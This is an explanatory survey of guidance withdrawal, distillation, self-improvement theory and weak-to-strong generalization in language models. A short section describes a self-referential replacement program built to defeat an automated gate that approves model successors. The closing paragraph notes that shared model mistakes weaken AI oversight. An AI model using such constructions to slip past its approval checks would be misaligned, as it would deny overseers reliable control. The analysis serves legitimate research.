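Let V be the set of all sums of feature lists from the inputs asked about so far, and W the set of all sums of feature lists from all possible inputs. Lu proves that the replies determine the answer for x exactly when φ(x) is in V, and that they guarantee a solver for every input exactly when V = W. If φ(x) is outside V, some change to the rule leaves every earlier reply the same but flips the answer for x. In the example, flipping whether each of the three digits is selected turns one surviving rule into the other. A learner might guess the right rule before V = W, but the replies couldn't confirm it.

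The protocol follows from this:

1. If V = W, remove the teacher.
2. Otherwise, let the learner propose a question within a time limit.
3. If the proposal adds nothing to V, or none arrives, take a question from a prepared list that covers W.
4. Ask the teacher, record the reply and return to step 1.

Every question adds a dimension to V, so the protocol needs at most r questions, where r is the dimension of W. No method can guarantee fewer, because there are 2^r possible rules and a yes-or-no reply may rule out only half of those remaining. The guarantee holds even if the learner keeps changing how it chooses questions.

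The theorem also allows a partial withdrawal. After asking about 3 and 5, the learner can already answer for half of all numbers, those whose last three digits match 0, 3, 5 or 6, so it could consult the teacher only about the rest.

All of this assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake. One wrong reply can cause the protocol to certify the wrong rule. Magazine editors do make mistakes, and they seldom know the exact form of the rule they are teaching.

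### Where the prepared list comes from

The protocol can detect that V = W only if someone has already described W. This is easy for the last three binary digits, because 1, 2 and 4 cover every case. But Lu shows that no general procedure can work out W when an arbitrary program computes the features.

To see why, take any program P and give each number n a single feature, which is 1 if P finishes within n steps and 0 otherwise. If P never finishes, the feature is always 0 and the learner needs no questions. If P ever finishes, even after a billion steps, the feature is 1 from then on and the learner needs one question. A procedure that always found W would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

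The same obstacle appears when the learner has a finite list of N candidate rules, written as programs. It needs a set of test inputs that includes, for any two candidates that compute different functions, an input on which they differ. With such a set, N − 1 questions are enough to identify the right rule. But two of the programs may compute the same function in different ways, and a search for an input on which they differ would never end. If someone guarantees that all the candidates compute different functions, the search always ends and a program can build the set.

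People who design a set of features can often describe it fully, so the result limits automation more than it limits them. The magazine could write at least one test item for every rule in its guide, which would catch gaps that a random sample misses. That still wouldn't give Lu's guarantee, because a language model's answers don't have to follow any known formula.

### Comparing rules for stopping

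Lu also tested six stopping rules in simulations with 8, 12 or 16 features. Most inputs came from a common subset, but a small share came from the full range and could involve features absent from the common inputs. The table covers four of the rules, with 600 trials in each condition. "Too early" means the learner removed the teacher while its error rate was above 2%. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of trials.

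| Stopping rule | Removed (10% full range) | Too early (10%) | Removed (1% full range) | Too early (1%) | Teacher's answers used (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable predictions | 99.83 | 32.17 | 100 | 0.67 | 24 |
| Statistical check | 88.00 | 0 | 90.67 | 0 | 953 |
| Exact certification, inputs as they arrive | 76.00 | 0 | 4.83 | 0 | 47 |
| Exact certification, prepared list | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 12 |

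The first rule removed the teacher once the learner's predictions had stayed the same at two checks in a row. When 10% of inputs came from the full range, this was too early in 193 of 600 trials. Predictions can look stable because no rare input has arrived to change them. When 1% of inputs come from the full range, the rule looks nearly safe only because missing a rare feature causes fewer errors overall. A learner that has missed one gets half of the full-range inputs wrong, which is 5% of all inputs in the first condition and 0.5% in the second.

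The statistical check required the learner to get 252 fresh inputs right, and allowed up to eight attempts. A learner with an error rate above 2% would pass one test less than 1% of the time. In the 1% condition, this check removed the teacher in 90.67% of trials, and the learners in those trials had a mean error rate of 0.335%. Missing a rare feature adds 0.5 percentage points to the error rate, so about two-thirds of these learners must still have been wrong on some inputs. Exact certification on the same kind of stream removed the teacher in only 4.83% of trials, because the rare features seldom appeared before the limit on questions. With a prepared list, it always removed the teacher, after 12 questions on average.

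If the magazine checks only once, it would need to find no errors in 149 randomly chosen items to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. That holds only while future items resemble the sample. The editors should separately test items in which a rare mistake, such as a libel, would be expensive.

### Fading the guidance during training

Developers often withdraw guidance gradually while the model is still training. *SKILL0* (2026) lowers the limit on the number of skills in an agent's prompt in equal steps. With six skills and four stages, the limits would be 6, 4, 2 and 0. It regularly tests the agent with and without each skill and uses the difference to decide which skills to keep for now. *SKILLC* (2026) argues that such comparisons should also shape the training. It runs the same tasks with and without skills and gives more of the credit to unaided success.

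A shrinking gap between a model's aided and unaided scores doesn't prove that the model has absorbed the guidance. Lu gives an example in which a model is right 40% of the time and an outside fallback corrects half of its errors, for a total of 70%. Unrelated training then raises the unaided score to 80% and the total to 90%. The fallback's contribution has dropped from 30 points to 10, although the model has absorbed none of its guidance. Removing the fallback would still double the error rate, from 10% to 20%.

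The schedule can also depend on the problem. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all of the model's attempts earn the same reward, so *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only in that case. *Teach to Learn* (2026) reduces the weight of hinted attempts as the model's unaided attempts start to give a useful signal, and reports better results than with fixed weights or two preset schedules. Fading hints too fast loses useful early feedback, while fading them too slowly keeps training the model with help it won't have later.

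The type of hint affects how easily a model can do without it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the hint "try factoring the left-hand side" with one that supplies the factors. The second hint contains the crucial step, so succeeding with it may not help the model solve the problem without it.

Mixing aided and unaided examples can also preserve the ability to use guidance. In *Towards Effective Experiential Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model short lessons from earlier attempts at maths problems. Every training example included lessons in the first round, half did in the second, and a quarter did in the third. Skipping the first reduction lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average unaided score from 28.47% to 25.76%. Its aided score, which also benefited from several rounds of attempts, fell from 35.68% to 32.92%. Reducing the share of examples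 with lessons therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to use them.

Bai and colleagues also fine-tuned the model between rounds on its own aided solutions, after rewriting half of them to remove mentions of the lessons. Without the rewriting, the unaided score was 25.77%, so leaving in references to the missing lessons lowered the score about as much as skipping the fading.

### Removing the experts from a routed system

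Some systems use a small model as a controller that sends parts of a task to stronger models. A high score for the whole system is weak evidence of what the controller could do alone. Nie, Wang and Liu (2026) tested this in *From Collaboration to Capability*. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter controller with reinforcement learning while it consulted three expert models, and the training covered the experts' replies as well as the controller's own text. They then fine-tuned it on 12,000 successful records, so it learned to write the experts' parts itself. The scores are averages over seven maths competitions.

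| System | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Controller after reinforcement learning, with experts | 46.22 |
| Same controller, experts removed | 37.67 |
| Controller after fine-tuning, no experts | 44.16 |
| Controller trained without experts throughout | 38.16 |

After the first stage, removing the experts lowered the controller's score by 8.55 points, to about the level of a controller that had never consulted any. Fine-tuning recovered 6.49 of those points, about half of which came from giving extra weight to the format of tool calls. The controller could still run Python code in every test, so part of the gain may be better use of Python rather than better reasoning.

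The average also hides changes on individual problems. Depending on the benchmark, the fine-tuned controller solved 46% to 56% of the problems it had previously solved only with experts. It also failed 15% to 25% of those it had previously solved alone, though some of these failures could be due to chance variation between attempts. Anyone planning to withdraw a source should therefore compare results problem by problem.

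### When the old guidance comes back

Guidance can return after the developer has withdrawn it. Someone at the magazine might reuse an old template that still contains the style guide, or paste the guide back in after a complaint. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that restoring the guidance often lowers accuracy, even when the successor has absorbed it.

The researchers used on-policy context distillation to train models in 14 combinations of model and task, and tested each trained model with and without the original context. In eight combinations, restoring the context reduced accuracy and often turned right answers into wrong ones. The table shows four of the 14 combinations, and its last column shows results from a remedy they call no-context anchoring.

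| Model and task | Original alone | Aided original | Successor alone | Successor with context | With context, after anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B taught by Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 0.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 70.1 |

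In the second row, the successor lost 41.2% of the games with the context that it had won without it. Some of those losses are probably due to chance, since each condition used a single randomly sampled attempt per game. The medical tests in the first row had no such randomness, yet adding the context still turned 15.7% of the successor's correct answers into wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which compares the teacher's output with what the student writes without the context. Nothing in it controls what the student does when the context is present, although training has changed the weights for both cases. Anchoring adds a second term,

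KL( p_S(·|x) ‖ p_S(·|c,x) ),

which pulls the student's answer with the context c towards its own answer without it. Training treats the unaided answer as fixed, so the pull works in one direction only. It needs just one extra calculation per step.

Anchoring made the context less likely to spoil a correct answer in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 points on average over all 14. But it can also remove help the student still needs. In the bottom row of the table, it cut the score with the context from 86.5% to 70.1%. A developer should therefore first check whether the successor still benefits from the context. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

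### Letting a program approve each successor

If the magazine retrains its model every month, it may want a program to decide whether each new model is good enough to replace the current one. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call such a program a gate in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They prove that if the proposed replacements can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

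Suppose performance means whether a program outputs 1 on a fixed test, and the current program outputs 0. Someone then proposes a replacement q that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on q itself.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

For every gate, there is a program q that is no better than the current one if the gate accepts it, and a real improvement if the gate rejects it. Such a q exists because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own code.

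Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time, because an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to find but doesn't remove it. A gate can still meet one of the two guarantees. For example, it can accept only replacements that come with a proof of improvement, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements.

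Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about single decisions is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general test of what programs do. The result also describes a worst case, and a successor trained on a style guide is unlikely to contain a copy of the gate. Lu's protocol avoids the problem because it checks only rules of a known form, not arbitrary code.

Time limits also avoid it. A gate that tests a fixed number of candidates, each for a fixed time, can find an improvement whenever one shows up within those limits. But that guarantee covers only the timed score. Suppose the current model can do ten tasks, all too slowly to finish in time, so its timed score is 0. The next version does one task quickly, eight slowly and one wrongly. Its timed score rises to 1, although it can now do only nine tasks. After five such updates, each approved by the gate because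 the timed score rose, the model does five tasks quickly and gets the other five wrong.

Here the loss doesn't depend on any trick in the proposals, so it is the more realistic danger for the magazine. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer time limit would reveal the loss. The editors could also review the gate's decisions themselves. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that uses human judgment, though people can make mistakes too.

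## What formal results say about exceeding the original

The theorem about gates limits how reliably a program can recognise a better successor, but not how good that successor can be. Results from computability theory, information theory and statistics are relevant to how good it can be. They seem to contradict each other, mostly because "exceed" is used in different senses. For example, according to one theorem, a model can't extend its reach by rewriting itself, yet programs have taught themselves superhuman chess.

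### Reach and oracles

Computability theory studies which problems a program can solve with no limit on its running time. An outside source is modelled as an *oracle*, an idealised device that correctly answers every question of one specified kind. For example, an oracle for the halting problem would report whether any given program ever finishes.

Lu uses oracles to compare an original with its successor. A stands for the original's resources, E for the outside source, and B for the successor's resources. A task D is a yes-or-no question asked of every whole number, such as whether it is prime. D ≤ A means that some program with access to A always finishes with the right answer. The reach of A is the set of all such tasks.

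Reach depends on the resources, not on any particular model, so increasing reach is much harder than solving a problem that the original failed in 64 attempts.

Written in these terms, Lu's definition of internalisation gives three premises for strictly greater reach:

1. No program with the original's resources can solve the task (D ≰ A).
2. The successor can solve it without separate access to the outside source (D ≤ B).
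3. Nothing earlier was lost, so the successor's resources can still supply everything the original's could (A ≤ B).

The proof is that if the original's resources could supply everything in B, they could also solve D, which contradicts the first premise. Without the third premise, each model might be able to do something the other can't, in which case neither would be strictly stronger.

The successor's reach also has an upper limit. If a program can work out everything in B from A and E together, that reach can match but not exceed the reach of the original with the outside source.

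### Why self-revision and training add no reach

Suppose a model rewrites its own code, its training procedure and even the procedure that proposes the rewrites. A single fixed program can reproduce the whole process:

1. Load the original's code and data.
2. Carry out each revision exactly as the model would, treating the improvement procedure as more data to be changed.
3. When the process settles on a solver, run it and return its answer.

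This program needs only the original's resources, so the original could already have solved any task the successor can solve, no matter how many revisions are made.

The argument requires that the choice between revisions also use only the original's resources. An editor who decides which version to keep counts as an outside source, and that choice can matter a great deal. For any single yes-or-no question, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct program, so the only difficulty is choosing between them.

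Training on an outside source's answers doesn't extend what a model can compute either, as long as the set of answers is fixed and finite. A program could include the whole set in its text without needing any resources beyond A. For example, a successor trained on a million answers from a halting oracle could repeat them all and might guess well on similar programs, but it couldn't solve the halting problem.

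Taken literally, this means Lu's definition of internalisation applies to little. Developers train on finite data, so a successor that runs alone can't satisfy both of the first two premises. Lu acknowledges that finite training doesn't establish a gain in reach, and that claiming one would require further assumptions about what the model represents. Benchmarks can't show such a gain either, because a lookup table could produce any finite set of correct answers.

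None of this limits practical improvement, as Lu shows with the example of a growing cache. Suppose a procedure can answer a question about any number but takes an hour, and the time limit is one second. It fails however often it tries. It then spends its spare time working through the numbers in order and storing the answers. After 1,000 hours, it can answer 1,000 of the questions instantly, and the table can keep growing indefinitely. The stored answers don't add any question that the original couldn't answer with enough time, but they let the procedure answer questions within one second that it couldn't before.

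Lu's paper is a single-author preprint. Much of its mathematics is standard, and Lu has checked parts of it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It is less certain that the theorems apply to language models, because the theorems cover exact yes-or-no answers from deterministic programs, while language models usually sample their answers and make mistakes.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use computability theory to ask when self-improvement can sustain itself. They construct a program that can simulate its own code, and suggest that a model needs a comparably complete description of itself before it can keep improving without outside help. They compare this to John von Neumann's remark that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines. They acknowledge that this threshold is a hypothesis. In support,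 they cite self-improvement loops that level off after a few rounds without outside feedback, but repeated mistakes by the model's own verifier could also explain that.

### What processing cannot add

The data-processing inequality concerns information about the world. Let W be an unknown fact, X everything that training starts from, and Y whatever training produces from X. If the process has no other access to W, then

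I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose Northgate Foods was founded in one of eight equally likely years, so identifying the year takes 3 bits of information. The only available document narrows this to the first four years, which provides 1 bit. The magazine can have a model rewrite the document, reason about it and generate a million training examples from it, but the successor still can't have more than 1 bit of information about the year. It may guess correctly, but over many such cases it will do no better than someone choosing at random from the four remaining years.

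A successor can outperform the aided original without violating the inequality, because X includes everything used in training, while the aided original receives only what is in its prompt. A successor trained on a thousand documents may have learned facts that aren't in the one document the original was given.

It also does not stop a successor from surpassing its advisers. If three editors each judge about 80% of disputed facts correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time, so a successor that learns the majority verdict can be more accurate than any of them.

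### What a limited learner can gain from computation

Deterministic processing can't increase Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. The stronger claim that it can't create information of any kind seems to miss something important. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, but the trained network's weights take up megabytes, and it plays at a superhuman level.

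*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard measures miss this because they assume a learner with unlimited computation. Such a learner could work out every consequence of the rules and would gain nothing from being shown them, but a learner with limited computation can benefit from seeing them.

Their alternative measure considers every program P that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and selects the one that minimises

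|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. For the winning program, the length is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure a learner can extract in the time available, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random.

For example, a 100-bit program might leave 1,000 bits unexplained, for a total of 1,100, while a 400-bit program leaves 500, for a total of 900. The longer program has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is its length, 400 bits. With more time, a slow 150-bit program might also leave only 500 bits unexplained. The epiplexity would then fall to 150 bits, because the learner could replace learned shortcuts with direct calculation.

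Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | Progress in training | What still looks random | Structure learned |
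|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Reaches its best quickly | Little | Little |
| 30 | None | Nearly everything | Little |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | A moderate amount | Much |

In all three cases, the first row determines the last, so the processing adds no Shannon information. Even so, rule 54 gave the model a lot to learn, while data from rule 30, which takes just as much computation to produce, taught it almost nothing. Generating more data is therefore not enough to teach a model something useful.

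A learner may also need abilities that the source of its data never used. A novelist can choose the murderer before planting the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this problem. A program drew up a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, wrote a sequence using the table, and hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to infer the hidden probabilities from the sequence, and in that one skill it exceeded the program, which never had to estimate anything.

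Higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task. In chess training data, placing each game's final position before its moves instead of after them raised epiplexity. Models trained on the reordered data were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

The argument is consistent with the data-processing inequality. With more computation, a model can learn to work out Northgate's profit margin from its revenue and costs, but it can't learn a founding year that no source gives.

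### Sharpening what the model already favours

Information theory sets limits but doesn't show how a model might improve without new information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study one way, which they call sharpening. Training makes the model more likely to give answers that the model itself already rates highly. In their main analysis, an answer's rating is its log-probability under the original model.

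A model may need training to produce the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and misses the most likely answer. If training raises that answer's probability above 0.5, greedy decoding will always find it.

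The simplest method is expert iteration with the original's own probabilities in place of the verifier. The original generates N answers to each request, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the answer to which the original assigns the highest probability.

This can work only if the best-rated answer is among the N. If each attempt has a 0.36 probability of producing it, seven attempts have a 96% chance of including it. At a probability of 0.001, fifty attempts have only a 5% chance, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000.

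Huang and colleagues express this as a coverage coefficient,

C = E[ 1 / π(y\*|x) ],

where π is the original model, x a request and y\* the answer it rates highest. The average runs over requests, so a few hard ones can dominate it. If y\* has a probability of 0.5 for half the requests and 0.001 for the rest, C is (2 + 1,000)/2, or 501.

They prove that any method that learns only by sampling answers from the original and reading off their probabilities needs, in the worst case, roughly

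C · log|Π| / ε²

samples, ignoring smaller factors. Here |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, and ε is the share of requests on which the successor may fail. The simple method comes close to this minimum. Halving the permitted failures takes about four times as many samples, although a version that tries harder requests more often reduces this to about twice as many.

Reinforcement learning can get around the need for coverage by adding a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. It can then use patterns across answers to find good ones that the original model hardly ever produces. However, the proof assumes that the model class has a suitable structure and that the best answer is rated clearly above the second best. The example given is a simple model with a known list of features, which is far from a real language model.

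Even with exploration, sharpening still trains the model toward the answer the original rates highest. This can make the model much better than the original at a single attempt, but it doesn't teach the model to solve problems where that answer is wrong. Here the aided original is the original with enough attempts to find its highest-rated answer, and the successor learns to find that answer in one attempt. By that measure, the successor can match the aided original but can't beat it.

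In experiments with fifty answers per question, choosing the most likely one beat sampling a single answer for every combination of model and task. It failed to beat greedy decoding when the original model was so weak that its probabilities were a poor guide, and when the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also trained models on the selected answers. Compared with the original model's greedy answers, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19.2% on competition maths but only 1.8% on school maths. They chose combinations of model and task that had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoints, so these results show that sharpening can work, but not how well it usually works.

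Coverage was high, since nearly every model gave at least one correct answer in fifty attempts. But several tasks were yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, on which fifty random guesses would nearly always include the right answer.

### How self-improvement levels off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict how much a model will gain from repeated rounds of self-improvement. They build on the generation-verification gap, the improvement a model gets from filtering its own answers, and describe how this gap closes over time.

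Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about the answers it writes, and U_v its uncertainty about the answers it selects after judging several. Lower is better for both. The model assumes that the gap between them drives improvement:

dU_s/dt = −α·(k·G − b), dU_v/dt = −β·(k·G − b), where G = U_s − U_v.

The constants α and β set how fast solving and verifying improve, with α larger than β. The constants k and b describe how strongly the gap drives learning and how much of the gap remains at the end. The solution is

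U_s(t) = U_s(∞) + (α·δ/(α − β)) · e^(−k(α−β)t), where δ = U_s(0) − U_v(0) − b/k.

The uncertainty therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off at U_s(∞). With invented values of U_s(0) = 1, U_v(0) = 0.6, α = 0.4, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0, the limit is 0.47. The model makes 78% of its total improvement in five rounds and 95% in ten, so another ten would add very little.

A better verifier lowers the final uncertainty. If U_v(0) is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the final uncertainty drops from 0.47 to 0.33. In the theory, outside data in effect improves the verifier, because answers from a stronger model replace some of those the model would have selected for itself.

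Sun and colleagues tested this with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the training problems. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school problems.

| Model and task | Original | Self-improvement alone | With outside answers | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3 | 45.1 | 46.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 60.5 |
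| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 91.2 |

Outside answers helped on MATH, but on GSM8K they made almost no difference to one model and slightly hurt the other. No successor matched DeepSeek-V3, the source of those answers.

The results support the theory only in part. The successor lost accuracy in just one case, the same one where outside answers made the initial selection worse. But on MATH, Llama gained more in the end than Phi-4-mini, even though outside answers improved its initial selection by only 1.0 point, compared with 5.9 for Phi-4-mini. Using the outside answers early also gave Llama a MATH score 2.2 points higher than using them late, although the theory predicts that timing hardly matters. That difference is large compared with the average gain of about 3.4 points.

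Sun and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning it describes the curves without deriving them from how training works. It fitted the uncertainty over ten rounds well, but many other curves that level off would too. Some values of the constants give a limit below zero, which is impossible for this measure of uncertainty. A fitted limit can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't prove that the trained model can't improve further. The limit also concerns uncertainty, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

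### Where the results agree

AlphaZero shows that training can greatly improve a program's skill without expanding what it could work out given unlimited time. It played far better after training, but a program with the same rules and unlimited time could already have worked out perfect play.

Similarly, the successor trained on rewritten articles did better than the original, which had the articles in its prompt. Its advantage was in computation, which the data-processing inequality doesn't restrict.

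| Result | Main assumption | Sense of "exceed" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness criterion | All three premises hold | Solving what no program with the original's resources could | Yes, but a successor trained on finite data and running alone can't meet the premises |
| Simulation of self-revision | Every revision and choice uses only the original's resources | Solving what no program with those resources could | No |
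| Fixed training answers | The set of answers is finite | Solving what no program with the original's resources could | No |
| Growing cache | Answers have a time limit | Solving what the original couldn't in any number of attempts within that limit | Yes, with no fixed ceiling |
| Data-processing inequality | Training has no further access to the fact | Knowing more about the world than the original and all its training material together | No, though the successor can still beat the aided original or an adviser |
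| Epiplexity | The learner has limited computation | Beating the original alone, or the source in a particular skill | Possible, but not guaranteed |
| Sharpening | The original's favourite answers are good, and sampling or exploration can find them | Beating the original alone in a single attempt | Yes, up to the quality of those favourite answers |
| Solver-verifier model | The fitted curve continues to hold | Beating the original alone | Yes, up to a limit that outside data may raise |

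## What experiments say about exceeding the original

Most of the successors described so far beat the unaided original. Results are more mixed for the three stronger senses of "exceed". A successor can often beat the aided original and sometimes the source of its guidance. Researchers still disagree about whether training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach.

### Beating the aided original

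Models trained with OPCD beat the aided original in every test, probably because they had practised on extra problems. Retrospective self-distillation, the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed, adds another advantage. Its self-teacher sees things that no aided original could. In each round, an agent attempts 200 tasks once each. The self-teacher then rescores every action with four kinds of guidance in its prompt:

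1. records of two similar past tasks that went well
2. lessons the model has written about its past successes and failures
3. the model's own comment on this particular step
4. everything that happened after the step, including the outcome.

The student trains to match the self-teacher without seeing any of this guidance. A developer could put the first two kinds in a prompt at run time, but the last two exist only after the attempt is over.

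On ALFWorld, the successor alone beat the aided original by 14.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 8.9 at 14 billion. Averages over three seeds imply smaller leads of 11.2 and 7.6. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the smaller successor led by 3.8 points and the larger one by almost nothing. Putting the guidance back in the prompt raised their scores by 3.3 and 6.1 points respectively, so they had not fully absorbed it. On SearchQA, the successor had no measurable lead.

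Even the ALFWorld lead doesn't prove that the model absorbed the guidance, because GRPO, which used only rewards, also beat the aided originals at both sizes, scoring 75.5% and 82.6% against their 65.4% and 72.0%. The lead also depends on how much help the original gets. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.7% when it could make up to three attempts at each task and reflect between them, compared with 76.6% for the successor in a single attempt. Across six combinations of task and model, the original with up to three attempts beat the successor in four, tied in one and lost in one.

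### What repeated rounds add

In retrospective self-distillation, the student's progress depends on whether its teacher improves too. Zhou and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld with the 8-billion-parameter model. With a frozen teacher, the student never scored above 68.2% in ten rounds, which is barely better than the aided original. With a teacher that copied the student after every round, the scores were:

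| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, % | 64.6 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 39.4 | 0.0 |

Each schedule had only one run, but the difference between them is large. Most of the successor's lead over the aided original seems to come from learning from a teacher that keeps improving, but the same arrangement eventually destroyed the model. The standard version of the method therefore keeps updating the teacher to follow the student until the score first drops, then freezes the teacher at its best version. Training uses no rewards, but deciding when to freeze the teacher still requires an outside score.

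The guidance also has to change. After three rounds, students scored 67.9% on unfamiliar households when the lessons and precedents came from the latest attempts, and 59.7% when they still came from round 1. Early corrections had the most effect. On ALFWorld, the student's probability of repeating an action the teacher disfavored fell by about a third between the first two rounds, and by only 6% over the next round.

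On SearchQA, scores changed little over all ten rounds, possibly because practice improves habits, such as searching a kitchen in a sensible order, while many trivia questions each need a different fact.

### How AlphaGo Zero absorbed its own search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, is the best-known case of a network that learned from an aided version of itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in 2017 in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It started from random play and repeated this loop:

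1. The network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search program explores about 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, and produces better move probabilities π.
3. The program plays whole games against itself using the search, and the rules determine the winner, z.
4. The network trains to predict both the search's probabilities and the winner.

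Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing, the loss in step 4 is

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p.

The first part improves the network's judgement of positions, and the second is the same kind of distillation that trains a model to follow a style guide. The search is the outside source, and the network using the search is the aided version. The table gives playing strength on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

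| System | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Without looking ahead, the network was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which did search. It was far stronger than its own early versions had been with search, since those began at the level of random play. But it was still 2,130 points below the same network with search. The network improved by absorbing the search, but each improvement also strengthened the search, so the network with search stayed ahead.

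AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days without the kind of collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw. This was probably because the rules of Go correctly determined the winner of every game, so the program could not keep rewarding its own mistakes.

### Beating the source

A model that imitates many people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained chess models on games between online players below a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500.

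The gain came from the way the models picked their moves. A setting called temperature, τ, changes each move's probability p to

p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the possible moves. At τ = 1, the model plays like a randomly chosen player from its training data, blunders included. Lower temperatures favour the most common move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly between two different mistakes. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, the model plays the best move 90% of the time. In another position, half the players make the same mistake, 40% find the best move and 10% play something else. At the same temperature, the model makes the common mistake 90% of the time. Low temperature therefore reduces mistakes that players make independently but reinforces the ones they share.

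A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the training games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. It can learn which expert to trust on which question, or combine knowledge that no single expert has. For example, a magazine's model might follow the business editor on accounts and the sports editor on football, and beat both on a story about a club's finances.

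A single weak source can also produce a better student, provided that the student already knows more than the source. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

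(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75, and the same strong model trained on correct answers 90, the student has closed half the gap between 60 and 90. GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth.

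The weak labels mainly indicated which task to do, and GPT-4 could use its own knowledge for the rest. The student has trouble learning supervisor mistakes that look random to it, but it can learn mistakes that follow a pattern, and in some experiments accuracy fell later in training as this happened. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that favors the student's own confident answers, which raised the recovered share on language tasks to nearly 80%. But this term would also reinforce the student's own confident mistakes.

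Shared mistakes may become a bigger problem as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that student models gain more from weak supervisors whose knowledge complements their own. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so one model can correct fewer of another's.

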